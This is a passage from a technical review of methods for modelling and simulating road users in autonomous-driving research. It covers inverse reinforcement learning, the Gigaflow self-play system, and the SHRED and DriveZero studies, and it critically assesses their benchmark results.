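A command specifies a driver's direction but not whether the driver is in a hurry. Inverse reinforcement learning can represent such preferences by inferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour would make sense.

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, split each driver's reward into two parts:

r_k(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w_k.

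Φ is a list of features of the situation and action that is the same for every driver, and w_k contains driver k's weights for them. The successor features Ψ_k(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of these features if the driver takes action a in situation s and then drives as usual. Their dot product with the weights, Ψ_k(s, a) · w_k, is the driver's Q-value.

For example, suppose the features are extra speed and lane changes. Two drivers are stuck behind a truck. Overtaking would give either of them successor features of (2, 1), and staying would give (0, 0). The first driver has weights of (1, −0.5), so overtaking is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The second cares less about speed and has weights of (0.2, −0.5), so overtaking is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Filos and colleagues assume that drivers choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so the first driver overtakes 82 per cent of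 the time and the second 48 per cent.

The system has to learn all of these quantities from behaviour. It adjusts each driver's Ψ and w until the resulting probabilities match the driver's recorded actions. It then recovers the features of a single step from the difference between two successive sums:

Φ(s, a) ≈ Ψ_k(s, a) − γ Ψ_k(s′, a′).

If the expected sum for speed is 2.0 now and 1.5 at the next step, and γ is 0.9, this step must have contributed 2.0 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. This is called inverse temporal-difference learning because temporal-difference learning normally goes in the other direction, from the rewards of single steps to their long-term sum.

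The ego vehicle observes its own rewards, which help to determine the shared features. It can evaluate another driver's policy with its own weights, as Ψ_k(s, a) · w_ego. At each step it considers every driver's policy, including its own, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Unlike Surrogate Q-learning, PsiPhi-Learning keeps both sets of weights, so it can use w_k to predict what the other driver will do and w_ego to decide whether to do the same.

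Filos and colleagues tested PsiPhi-Learning in a simple highway simulator where the ego vehicle observed the states and actions of the five nearest cars. When the scripted drivers differed in preferred speed, lane and following distance, PsiPhi-Learning learned faster than pure imitation and ordinary deep Q-learning. When all drivers had the ego vehicle's goal, imitation was fastest. When the other cars stood still, imitation did badly because there was nothing useful to copy, but PsiPhi-Learning did about as well as ordinary deep Q-learning.

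In a roundabout test, the system predicted about 95 per cent of other cars' actions in data held back from training, compared with just over 80 per cent for direct imitation. When it learned only from recordings of other drivers, without the ego vehicle's own experience, it did no better than imitation. Trying out different tasks apparently taught the system features of the roundabout that also mattered to the other drivers. Those drivers were trained programs, however, and probably more consistent than people.

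The method requires a record of states and actions that identifies the driver, because each driver has separate successor features and weights. This suits a simulator with a few recurring drivers. The drone recordings from German motorways typically cover only a few seconds of each vehicle's drive, which leaves little data for estimating each driver's preferences. Filos and colleagues also leave out situations where drivers reason about each other's reasoning, as two drivers at a merge might.

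### Deep inverse Q-learning

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, also assume that a driver chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). The frequencies of two actions then reveal the difference between their Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s).

Suppose drivers behind a slow truck move left 73 per cent of the time and stay in their lane otherwise. The difference in value between the two actions is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0, in favour of moving left. If the discounted value of the next state is 5.6 after moving left and 4.4 after staying, future value accounts for a difference of 1.2. The immediate reward for moving left must therefore be 0.2 lower than for staying. These drivers dislike changing lanes, but they usually do it to get past the truck.

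With more than two actions, inverse Q-learning compares each action with the average of the others. A neural network estimates the action probabilities, so the method can handle situations that never repeat exactly. It needs to observe the state, the action and the next state, but not the rewards. Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning take much longer because they repeatedly guess a reward function and work out the best behaviour under it. In a small grid world tested by Kalweit and colleagues, the basic version of inverse Q-learning took 21 minutes, while a widely used older method took about eight hours.

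The driving test used recordings of a trained DeepSet-Q agent on the simulated three-lane highway. The new agent had to adopt this driving style while also keeping right whenever the gap there was at least 20 seconds long, a rule the recorded agent had not followed. To enforce the rule, the algorithm excluded forbidden actions both when it chose an action and when it calculated future values. After training on 50,000 recorded steps, the new agent drove only slightly slower than the original and did not break the rule in any of the 260 test scenarios. It still drove well when trained on 1,000 steps, or about half an hour of driving.

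An agent trained for equally long on the true reward did much worse. Kalweit and colleagues think this is because the inferred reward already contains information about the long term. They used the inferred reward to train a driver and did not try to forecast surrounding traffic. The same calculation could work for other cars if their actions are observable, though the demonstrator in this experiment was another program with a known, simple goal.

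### When several preferences fit the same behaviour

Action frequencies determine only the differences between rewards in the same situation. In the truck example, rewards of −0.2 for moving left and 0 for staying fit the data exactly as well as 0.8 and 1.0, which add 1 to both. Kalweit and colleagues' equations leave one such added constant undetermined in every state. Filos and colleagues prove a similar result for PsiPhi-Learning. It recovers features that explain the behaviour, but these may be "potentially-shaped", meaning that they include extra terms that cancel out over time.

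For instance, suppose a driver is indifferent to being in the left lane, and we change their reward by adding 0.9 points for entering it, −0.1 for every further step there and −1 for leaving. Discounted at γ = 0.9, these terms add up to zero however long the driver stays. The altered reward therefore predicts the same lane changes as the original, so we can't distinguish the two with any amount of data from this road.

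The difference can matter when conditions change. Suppose the inferred driver earns the 0.9 points for moving left, because that action always succeeded in the recordings. In denser traffic, the car behind may close the gap and force the driver to abort. The inferred driver would still earn 0.9 points for each failed attempt and keep trying, while the real driver has no such incentive.

Mistakes are also hard to distinguish from preferences. A driver who overtakes only half the time may care little about speed, or may care a lot but often fail to notice the gap. Both methods treat every action as a noisy choice by someone who knows the alternatives, so they would assign the driver the same weak preference for speed in either case.

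Sometimes the relevant preference has not yet affected the driver's behaviour. Two drivers who will take different exits may drive identically for the kilometre before the first exit. Until they separate, a forecast has to allow for both exits, much as LAV checks every command it predicts to be likely.

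## Gigaflow: one policy driving every road user

A system that observes real traffic has to infer what other drivers want, and the same behaviour often fits several sets of preferences. In a simulator, researchers can choose the preferences. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple did this in Gigaflow, published in 2025. A single policy drives every simulated driver, but each driver has its own reward weights, which the others can't observe. Training uses no recordings of human driving.

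Each simulated world has between 1 and 150 road users on one of eight CARLA maps, which the simulator stretches, skews or mirrors to make 128 variants. Every road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, often through up to three intermediate points. Merges, traffic jams and other encounters arise without scripting because many drivers are trying to get to different places on the same roads.

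Pedestrians and cyclists follow the same policy as cars. The simulator draws a length between 0.8 and 7 metres and a width between 0.8 and 3 metres for each road user, so the smallest take up about as much room as a pedestrian. But they steer and accelerate like cars, and Chang and colleagues point out that they also get their destinations the same way cars do.

### What each driver can observe

The policy receives much more information about the vehicle it is driving than about any other:

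| Information | Own vehicle | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Position, heading and speed | Yes | Yes |
| Length and width | Yes | Yes |
| Current acceleration | Yes | No |
| Response to throttle and steering | Yes | No |
| Destination | Yes | No |
| Reward weights | Yes | No |

It also receives stop lines, traffic lights and two kinds of map points. Up to 80 points along the lanes, spaced 40 metres apart, give the remaining distance to the next goal. Another 80 points trace the nearest road edges in finer detail. The set encoders described earlier condense these lists, and three larger layers turn the result into probabilities for 12 actions.

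An action combines one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration. The strongest braking action lowers forward acceleration by 15 metres per second squared for each second it lasts. A training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so an average car travelling at constant speed that takes this action is braking at 4.5 metres per second squared by the end of the step, close to the limit of 5.

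The policy has no memory of earlier steps, so if a car ahead is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, the input doesn't show whether that car has been slowing down or speeding up.

### Reward weights as an input

In simplified form, a driver's reward at each step is

r = goal − (α_collision + 0.1v) · collision − α_road · off-road − α_red · red light − α_comfort · harsh movement + smaller terms.

Here v is speed in metres per second. Each event term is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, except "harsh movement", which counts how many comfort limits the driver exceeds. Reaching an intermediate point or the destination earns 1. The smaller terms cover lane position, direction, progress and reversing. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws α_collision and α_road between 0 and 3, α_red between 0 and 1, and α_comfort between 0 and 0.1.

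A driver at a red light might expect future rewards worth 2 points once past it. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, waiting 10 seconds, or 33 steps, reduces the value of those rewards to 2 × 0.999³³, or about 1.935, a loss of about 0.065. If we ignore the risk of a crash and the smaller terms, any driver whose α_red is below 0.065 would gain by running the light, which is between 6 and 7 per cent of drivers. If the light stayed red for a minute, the loss would be about 0.36, and more than a third of drivers would gain by running it.

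Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. The policy still waited at much longer red lights in the benchmarks, since it has no memory and can't track how long it has waited.

Gigaflow's policy receives 12 reward settings as input, so the same network can wait at a red light as one driver and run it as another. Without these inputs, it could learn only a single compromise between drivers with different rewards. This technique, called reward conditioning, also lets users choose a driving style after training by changing the inputs.

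The researchers tried 200 random combinations of settings in nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths to find out which settings matter most. The preferred position within the lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal. The collision weight was not among the six most influential settings. At least in those scenes, the settings apparently affected where cars drove more than how much risk they took.

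Some drivers in training behave erratically regardless of their weights. Up to 5 per cent occasionally receive no information about other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The simulator excludes their experience from the training data, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without learning to imitate them.

### Uncertainty without a prediction module

LAV forecasts paths for each nearby car and checks them against the ego vehicle's plan. Gigaflow's policy goes directly from the observation to an action. It can still take other drivers' likely behaviour into account, because training averages over everything it can't observe. Write o for the observation, c for the driver's own settings, and h for the hidden destinations and settings of everyone else. The value of the situation is then

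V(o, c) = Σ_h P(h | o) · V(o, c, h).

P(h | o) is the share of training encounters that look like o in which the hidden facts are h. These shares affect what the network learns because common kinds of driver appear in the training data more often than rare ones. No part of the network calculates the shares.

Suppose a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. In situations that look like this one, 49 of 50 oncoming drivers slow down in time and the other one does not. Waiting for the car to pass takes 13 steps, or about four seconds, and reduces future rewards of 2 points by 0.026. A crash at 5 metres per second costs 0.5 points plus the driver's collision weight. If we count a crash as this penalty alone, turning immediately gains, on average,

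cautious driver (α_collision = 3): 0.98 × 0.026 − 0.02 × 3.5 = −0.045

bold driver (α_collision = 0.2): 0.98 × 0.026 − 0.02 × 0.7 = +0.011.

Training therefore makes the cautious driver more likely to wait and the bold one more likely to turn, without either having to identify which oncoming driver is dangerous.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested how the Gigaflow policy reacts to a scripted car, which kept a constant speed in some runs and yielded or stopped in others. The policy turned left if an oncoming car yielded and waited if it didn't. It overtook a car that stopped in the road. When it had to turn around, it made a three-point turn if the oncoming car stopped and otherwise drove around the block.

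As with a pool of level-k drivers, these shares come from the training traffic and may be wrong for a real road. A separate predictor could be retrained on local traffic and its forecasts checked against recordings, but Gigaflow's policy produces no forecasts.

### Training on everyone's experience

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, and PPO trains on the pooled experience of all their drivers except the erratic ones. The actor and the critic are separate networks with about 3 million weights each, or 6 million in total. The researchers found that sharing weights between the two made the final policy less robust.

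Most of this experience is uneventful. On an empty straight road, the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and PPO learns almost nothing from these steps. Advantage filtering discards them before the update. The threshold is 1 per cent of the largest absolute advantage, averaged over recent rounds. If that average is about 4, the filter drops every step with an advantage between about −0.04 and 0.04.

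The filter removed about 80 per cent of the samples on average and raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In shorter training runs, it also led to a better policy. Without it, the score on one set of CARLA routes levelled off much lower, and drivers failed to reach up to 5 per cent of their goals in time.

The filter may also make drivers more cautious than their weights alone would make them. In the left-turn example, a threshold of 0.04 would remove the 49 small gains of 0.026 and keep the one crash. The bold driver would then learn to wait, at least until the critic's estimates adjusted.

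A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers estimate that training cost less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at under $8,000.

The policy needed much of that distance to learn some skills. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 1 billion steps, only the cars on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes did too, and after 100 billion, or 90 million kilometres, every car got through reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took the full trillion steps.

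Once crashes were very rare, bugs in the simulator caused many of those that remained. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched videos of collisions to separate driving errors from programming errors. Many of the last cases of "leaving the road" came from gaps, some less than a millimetre wide, between neighbouring lanes in the map files.

### Probing the value network

The critic's estimates give some indication of what the system has learned about danger, although the critic plays no part in driving. The researchers placed the ego vehicle at every possible position on a stretch of road, facing along the nearest lane, and mapped the critic's value for each. The values in a sharp corner were lower when the car was going faster.

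The researchers then added another vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour. When the ego vehicle was stationary, the critic's values were low in front of the other vehicle, where the ego vehicle would be hit. As the ego vehicle's speed increased, the low values shifted to the area behind the other vehicle, where the ego vehicle would run into it. The critic evidently accounts for relative speed as well as distance.

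The critic also responds to distant events. When the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the values along the usual route fell and the policy took a different route. The critic estimates rewards over the rest of the drive, whereas LAV's ten waypoints cover only a short stretch of road.

Another probe removed one vehicle at a time. The effect of vehicle j on the critic is

ΔV_j = V(scene without j) − V(scene),

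so if the value is 1.2 with a certain car present and 1.5 without it, the car lowers the value by 0.3. For the actor, the researchers measured how much the action probabilities depended on the vehicle's presence, using mutual information. If the policy brakes 90 per cent of the time with the car there and 10 per cent without it, and we treat both cases as equally likely, the result is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 if the car made no difference and 1 if it completely determined whether the policy braked.

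The value can change even when the action does not. When a speeding car approaches a queue at a red light, the value falls for a driver in the queue, but the driver's action may stay the same because there is nowhere to go. If we tested only the policy's actions, it would look as if the system had missed the danger.

However, removing vehicles one at a time can miss some that matter. If two cars block the same gap, removing either one leaves it blocked, so both may appear irrelevant. The probes also measure only how sensitive the networks are to a vehicle, and a network can react strongly to a car even if it would predict that car's next move incorrectly.

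### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Other vehicles | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | CARLA's rule-based traffic | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | CARLA's rule-based traffic | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | CARLA's rule-based traffic | 83 | 92 |
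| nuPlan | IDM cars following lane centres | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | IDM cars following recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.16 |

The earlier CARLA scores come from a hand-designed expert by Jaeger and colleagues, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reran under their own conditions. The expert's score on the LAV routes varied by 9 points between runs, so Gigaflow's lead there is uncertain. The simulator gave both drivers the exact positions of all road users, so Gigaflow's 99 is not comparable with the 45 that LAV scored using cameras and a laser scanner. Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA maps, so these routes tested it on new traffic more than on new roads.

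In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars started where human drivers had been recorded, and in Waymax they also followed the recorded paths. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled their speed, so the policy never had to negotiate with a human. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it describes these recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers".

The researchers calculate the Waymax score with their own formula, which multiplies progress by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07, presumably because errors in the recorded positions make some vehicles overlap, so the policy's score of 99.16 is not evidence that it drives better than people. The policy does drive differently from people, and was on average 5.87 metres from where the human had been at the same moment, compared with 2.26 metres for an imitation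 policy.

Results on WOSAC, the realism test, were similar. Gigaflow scored 0.62, against 0.66 for the best entry of 2023, 0.72 for the recorded humans and 0.50 for cars that never move. That is a good result for a system trained without human data. Its speeds were among the least human aspects of its driving. It scored 0.26 for speed, while the five entries ranked above it scored between 0.43 and 0.48.

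### Who caused the collisions

The researchers reviewed every collision in the two benchmarks based on recorded scenes. They found 15 in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor errors, such as a road user appearing inside the ego vehicle. In four, a pedestrian whose movements were replayed from a recording walked into the ego vehicle while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way. In the remaining two, another vehicle ran a red light.

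In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed 55.6 per cent to the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved straight into the ego vehicle. In another 41.7 per cent, the ego vehicle was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began. They judged the remaining five collisions (2.7 per cent) to be avoidable and the policy's fault, though sensor errors or aggressive IDM cars also contributed.

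The system's own developers made these judgements, though they published videos of the collisions. Fault is also a more lenient standard than their goal for training, which was a defensive driver who stays safe even when others behave erratically. By that standard, the two collisions with red-light runners deserve as much attention as the five at-fault ones, because human drivers also run red lights.

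### Seventeen years among cautious copies

In Gigaflow's best-known result, the policy averages 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give human averages of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

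The test used much easier traffic than training did. Each world had 50 vehicles, all driven by copies of the policy with the collision, off-road and red-light weights at their maximum. The vehicles were at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, which ruled out pedestrians. Traffic lights worked normally and vehicles responded precisely to the controls. The policy chose an action 15 times a second, up from about three in training, and received vehicle sizes enlarged by 10 centimetres on each side as a safety margin. The average speed works out at about 20 kilometres an hour.

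Within those limits, the result is impressive because it shows that the policy can drive for years without losing control of the car, and that cautious copies of it can share junctions and merges almost without error. This reliability is useful in a traffic simulator, where random crashes would spoil an experiment. The count was also stricter than the human statistics, which miss many minor bumps because nobody reports them to the police.

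But the figure contains very little information about driving among people, because all 50 drivers learned the same conventions from the same training run, and people may follow different ones. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that maximises reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

The Waymax results give a sense of how much the traffic matters. When other software drove the surrounding cars, the same policy went from one incident in 17.5 years to about one an hour. The 44,097 Waymax scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total. The policy was at fault in five collisions, about one every 20 hours, but including those blamed on IDM cars, there was one roughly every 54 minutes. Waymax scenes include data errors and many difficult encounters, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary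 driving either.

Real sensors would add further errors. Training includes some noise and hides part of the map, but the policy still receives a list of positions and speeds. According to *Pictura* (2026), hardly any on-board sensor could supply such a list. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces it with simple rendered images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception.

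In July 2026, *TerraZero* still described Gigaflow as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving. Sisask and colleagues report that an attempt in Estonia to build a similar system fell short of Gigaflow's performance.

### A smaller version on one graphics processor

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, also from February 2025, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained a shared policy at a far smaller scale than Gigaflow. They wanted dependable traffic for simulators, because leading imitation models reproduced human paths well but still had collisions in 5 to 6 per cent of scenarios.

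Their policy has about 50,000 weights and trained for a day on one graphics processor. It trained on nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset instead of random traffic. Each vehicle starts where a real one did and has to come within 2 metres of where the human driver ended up. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for colliding or touching the edge of the road. All the drivers have the same reward weights, so they differ only in their vehicles and destinations. There are no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

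On 10,000 scenes held back from training, 99.81 per cent of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. These averages include vehicles that start almost at their goals and only have to stay put. Without those vehicles, the rates were 99.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. Once the policy had trained on 10,000 different scenes, it performed as well on new scenes as on the ones it had trained on.

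Even so, at least one vehicle failed in 8 to 9 per cent of the scenes (the paper gives both 896 and 862 as the number of scenes). Small failure rates add up when many vehicles share a scene. If each of ten vehicles independently fails 0.89 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9911¹⁰, or about 8.6 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues put the overall crash rate at about one every 30 minutes, which they describe as well below human ability.

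Roundabouts made up 15 per cent of the scenes with the worst collision rates. Other collisions happened at busy junctions and on fast roads, where one driver had to let another pass or make room. Large vehicles had trouble with tight corners and narrow entrances. The nine-second limit contributed too, because vehicles with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time.

The policy also struggled with tasks that were rare in its data. Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes, so that drivers had to turn around, and the success rate fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes restored the success rate to 100 per cent, though they don't report a test on new, similar scenes. They also don't establish how closely their drivers resemble real ones, since the reward is the same for any route to the goal that avoids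 collisions and stays on the road.

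## SHRED and DriveZero: testing how much road users should share

In Gigaflow, even pedestrians share the cars' policy, actions and reward formula. Two systems from autumn 2026 provide evidence on whether road users should share that much. SHRED gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate ways of moving, separate rewards and partly separate networks. DriveZero tests whether a car learns to drive better when its policy also controls other cars around it.

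### What SHRED shares

SHRED stands for Self-Play for Heterogeneous Road-Users without Expert Demonstrations. Chang and colleagues trained it from random weights, using real road maps but no recordings of how people moved on them. All road users share the same encoders, which process the road, the traffic signals, nearby road users, and the user's own state and goal. Each type of road user then has its own recurrent memory, actor output and value output. A car and a pedestrian at the same crossing need similar information about it but make different decisions.

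The types also differ outside the network:

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | 12 | 50, including standing still | 49 |
| Basic top speed (m/s) | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Goals | Along the lanes | 10–30 m away, over a crossing or along the road edge | 20–60 m away along the lanes |
| Collision penalty | 2–4, doubled for hitting a pedestrian | 0.5–2 | 1–3 |
| Other reward terms | Lane keeping, comfort | Penalties for walking in the road and for hurrying | Bonus for riding near the road edge |

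SHRED uses reward conditioning, as Gigaflow does, and draws each weight from a range. A pedestrian loses between 0.5 and 2 points for every second in the road outside a crossing. Even at the lowest rate, a pedestrian who takes five seconds to cross loses 2.5 points, while reaching a goal earns only 1. With these weights, SHRED's pedestrians should seldom have a reason to jaywalk across a wide road.

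### Why rewards of different sizes cause trouble

When a car hits a pedestrian, the driver can lose 8 points plus a speed penalty, while the pedestrian may lose only 0.5. This difference is a problem for the critic because its training minimises squared errors, and the road users with the largest returns produce most of the error.

Suppose the standard deviation of returns is 4 points for drivers and 0.5 points for pedestrians, and the critic's estimates for one driver and one pedestrian are each off by a quarter of a standard deviation. The errors are then 1 point and 0.125 points, and their squares are 1 and about 0.016. The driver accounts for over 98 per cent of the total squared error, although both estimates are equally poor relative to the spread of returns for their type. Separate value outputs don't solve this on their own, because both errors still change the shared encoders.

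SHRED uses a method called PopArt to put the types on the same scale. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each type, and the critic learns to predict the normalised return,

u = (G − μ) / σ,

where G is the actual return. Both errors in the example become 0.25 and count equally. To get back to points, the system calculates μ + σu.

The mean and standard deviation keep changing as the policy improves. If the drivers' mean rises from 2 to 3 and their standard deviation from 4 to 5, an output of 0.5 that used to stand for 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 points would now stand for 3 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5 points. PopArt prevents this jump by adjusting the weights of the output layer at the same time. The new output is (4 × 0.5 + 2 − 3) / 5 = 0.2, which still stands for 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4 points.

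SHRED also standardises the advantages within each type before the PPO update, because large advantages for cars could otherwise dominate the actor's training in the same way. Chang and colleagues report no training run without these corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections contribute.

### Realism with and without separate types

Chang and colleagues measured realism on the 2023 version of WOSAC. One of its component scores compares simulated and recorded traffic by time to collision, the time left before a vehicle would hit something if nothing changed.

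| System | Overall realism | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| SHRED | 0.631 | 0.894 |
| SHRED with shared dynamics, rewards and policy parts | 0.604 | 0.879 |
| Gigaflow | 0.619 | 0.808 |

SHRED's lead of 0.027 over its shared version is about an eighth of the gap between motionless vehicles and recorded humans on this test, and its lead over Gigaflow is about a twentieth of that gap. The comparison with Gigaflow is uneven, because a script controlled Gigaflow's pedestrians in the test, while SHRED's policy controlled all three types of road user. The shared version has most of SHRED's advantage in time to collision, so that part of the advantage can't come from treating the types separately.

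The comparison between the two versions of SHRED is cleaner, but the shared version is unusual because it gave all road users the pedestrian's way of moving and the car's rewards, so cars could turn on the spot. Vehicles lost more realism than the other types of road user, with their score falling from 0.641 to 0.614. Gigaflow does the opposite and makes pedestrians move like cars.

A further test on the 2024 version of WOSAC compared the full system with versions that shared dynamics, rewards or both across types of road user. The full system scored 0.721. Sharing only the dynamics lowered the score to 0.718, and sharing only the rewards lowered it to 0.714. Sharing both lowered it to 0.686, a much bigger loss than the other two combined. However, this last version also merged the separate parts of the policy network, which may explain some of the extra loss. The results are good evidence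 against giving every type the same dynamics and rewards, but they don't show how much of the network the types could share, because no version merged the network parts while keeping dynamics and rewards separate.

A model trained to imitate human recordings still produced more realistic traffic, scoring 0.752. SHRED's pedestrians did form more groups as Chang and colleagues raised the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, although no reward encouraged grouping. This is weak evidence of realistic behaviour, because people walking along the same pavement will line up anyway, and the only comparison was with pedestrians frozen in place.

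### Driving among learned pedestrians

More realistic traffic should matter to the ego vehicle if it later meets similar road users. Chang and colleagues tested this on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds difficult situations to nuPlan scenes, such as construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, and overtaking with oncoming traffic. They compared SHRED with a vehicle-only version trained on the same maps with the same vehicle dynamics and rewards. In that version, cars still learned through self-play, but pedestrians crossed and jaywalked according to scripts, and there were no cyclists.

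| Policy | Official 80 scenes | All 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| SHRED, vehicle-only | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| TerraZero planner | 70.87 | 71.31 |

SHRED gained 13.3 points over the vehicle-only version on the official set but only 3.5 on the full one. If the full set includes the 80 official scenes, as its name suggests, the average gain on the other 255 was 0.4 points. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the concentration of demanding interactions in the official set. But about a dozen scenes going from complete failure to a score of 90 could produce the larger gain. They report neither the spread between training runs nor separate scores for scenes with pedestrians.

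The last row makes the result harder to interpret. *TerraZero* describes a planner trained to control only vehicles, and it beat SHRED on both sets. SHRED omits this planner from its comparison, although five of SHRED's six authors also worked on TerraZero. The planner trained among scripted pedestrians, construction cones, crashed cars and rule-based traffic, which resemble the situations in InterPlan. The two vehicle-only policies differ by 16.7 points on the official set, more than the total gain from learned pedestrians and cyclists. Their networks and training also differ, so the cause is uncertain, but practice with obstacles like those in the test may matter as much as how the pedestrians are controlled.

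### DriveZero: adding cars run by the same policy

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi. A teacher model, DriveRL, first learns to drive by PPO with access to the exact positions of other road users. A camera-based network then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. The self-play study concerns only the teacher.

DriveRL normally controls only the ego vehicle. Each training world starts from a recorded nuPlan scene. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in half of the worlds and mostly follow the Intelligent Driver Model in the other half. Pedestrians always repeat their recorded movements. In the self-play version, the policy also drives up to ten other vehicles, each with its own observation and goal.

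He and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of nuPlan scenes, with human replay and with IDM traffic:

| Scenes | Test traffic | Ego vehicle only | Best self-play version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118 scenes) | Replay | 95.16 | 95.09 |
| Val14 | IDM | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Test14-hard (272 scenes) | Replay | 89.97 | 90.04 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 89.18 | 88.96 |
| Test14-random (261 scenes) | Replay | 94.50 | 95.04 |
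| Test14-random | IDM | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| Mean | | 93.01 | 93.11 |

They conclude that self-play is feasible but gives no consistent advantage. The largest difference, 0.63 points on 261 scenes, is equivalent to fewer than two scenes going from a score of 0 to 100. The self-play column shows the best of four versions, and the other three averaged between 92.24 and 92.40.

The self-play version trained in a quarter as many worlds as the other version but for twice as many updates, so it got about half as much experience from the ego vehicle's position. It also used slightly fewer recorded scenes. These differences may have hurt its performance, though it could have gained extra experience from controlling the other cars.

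Despite the result, He and colleagues use self-play to train the version of DriveRL that drives a small fleet of real vehicles. They have demonstrated it on a crowded urban road but report no comparison there with a version trained without self-play. Their choice shows confidence in self-play, but the demonstration does not test whether self-play improves the driving.

### How test traffic can hide a benefit

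He and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the benchmark, because interacting more naturally with IDM cars does not earn a higher score. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for this view in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, pointing out that a rule-based planner scores about 92 on Val14 by following its lane and checking a few possible speeds for collisions.

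As in the level-k experiments, policies also tend to do best in the kind of traffic they trained in. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy only by self-play and tested it on 1,000 scenes selected for difficult interactions. It scored 59 among copies of itself, 45 among IDM cars and 37 with human replay. It caused almost no collisions among copies, but its collision rate in IDM traffic was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. DriveRL's ego-only version had a similar advantage in the nuPlan tests because it had trained entirely in replayed and rule-based traffic, the kinds of traffic those tests use.

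*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars in nuPlan with learned ones that react more like people. On Test14-random, the recorded human drive scored 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 among the learned ones. The same change lowered the score of a planner that uses IDM from 72.42 to 70.75. These shifts are far larger than any difference in DriveZero's study, so tests in more human-like traffic could plausibly favour either version.

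### Two studies that vary different things

InterPlan's cars also follow IDM, and SHRED still improved there, so the test traffic can't be the only reason the two studies got different results. A simpler reason is that they varied different road users. Both versions of SHRED learned among cars run by their own policy and differed only in their pedestrians and cyclists. DriveZero's study varied the cars, while the pedestrians always repeated their recorded movements. So learned pedestrians could help the ego vehicle even if learned cars do not.

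The tests also left different amounts of room for improvement. The ego-only DriveRL scored 5 to 11 points below a perfect score on every nuPlan test, so it could not have gained 13 points on any of them. SHRED's vehicle-only version was almost 46 points below a perfect score on the official InterPlan set.

Finally, DriveZero's worlds begin from recorded traffic, in which people had usually avoided or resolved conflicts. SHRED's begin with road users at random positions and goals taken from the map, which probably creates awkward encounters more often. Starting conditions alone can affect the results. When Chang and colleagues removed the random starts and goals, SHRED's realism score on WOSAC 2024 fell from 0.721 to 0.711, a larger drop than sharing either the dynamics or the rewards alone caused.

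A controlled comparison would use the same simulator, maps, starting scenes, goals, network, vehicle dynamics and rewards for every version. It would also keep the number of each type of road user constant, so that a version without learned cyclists still has scripted ones. The researchers would then switch one type at a time between learned and scripted control, repeat each training run several times, and test every version in the same mix of traffic, including some kinds of traffic that no version had trained in. Finding out how much of the network the types can share would require a separate experiment that merges their memory and outputs without changing the dynamics or rewards.

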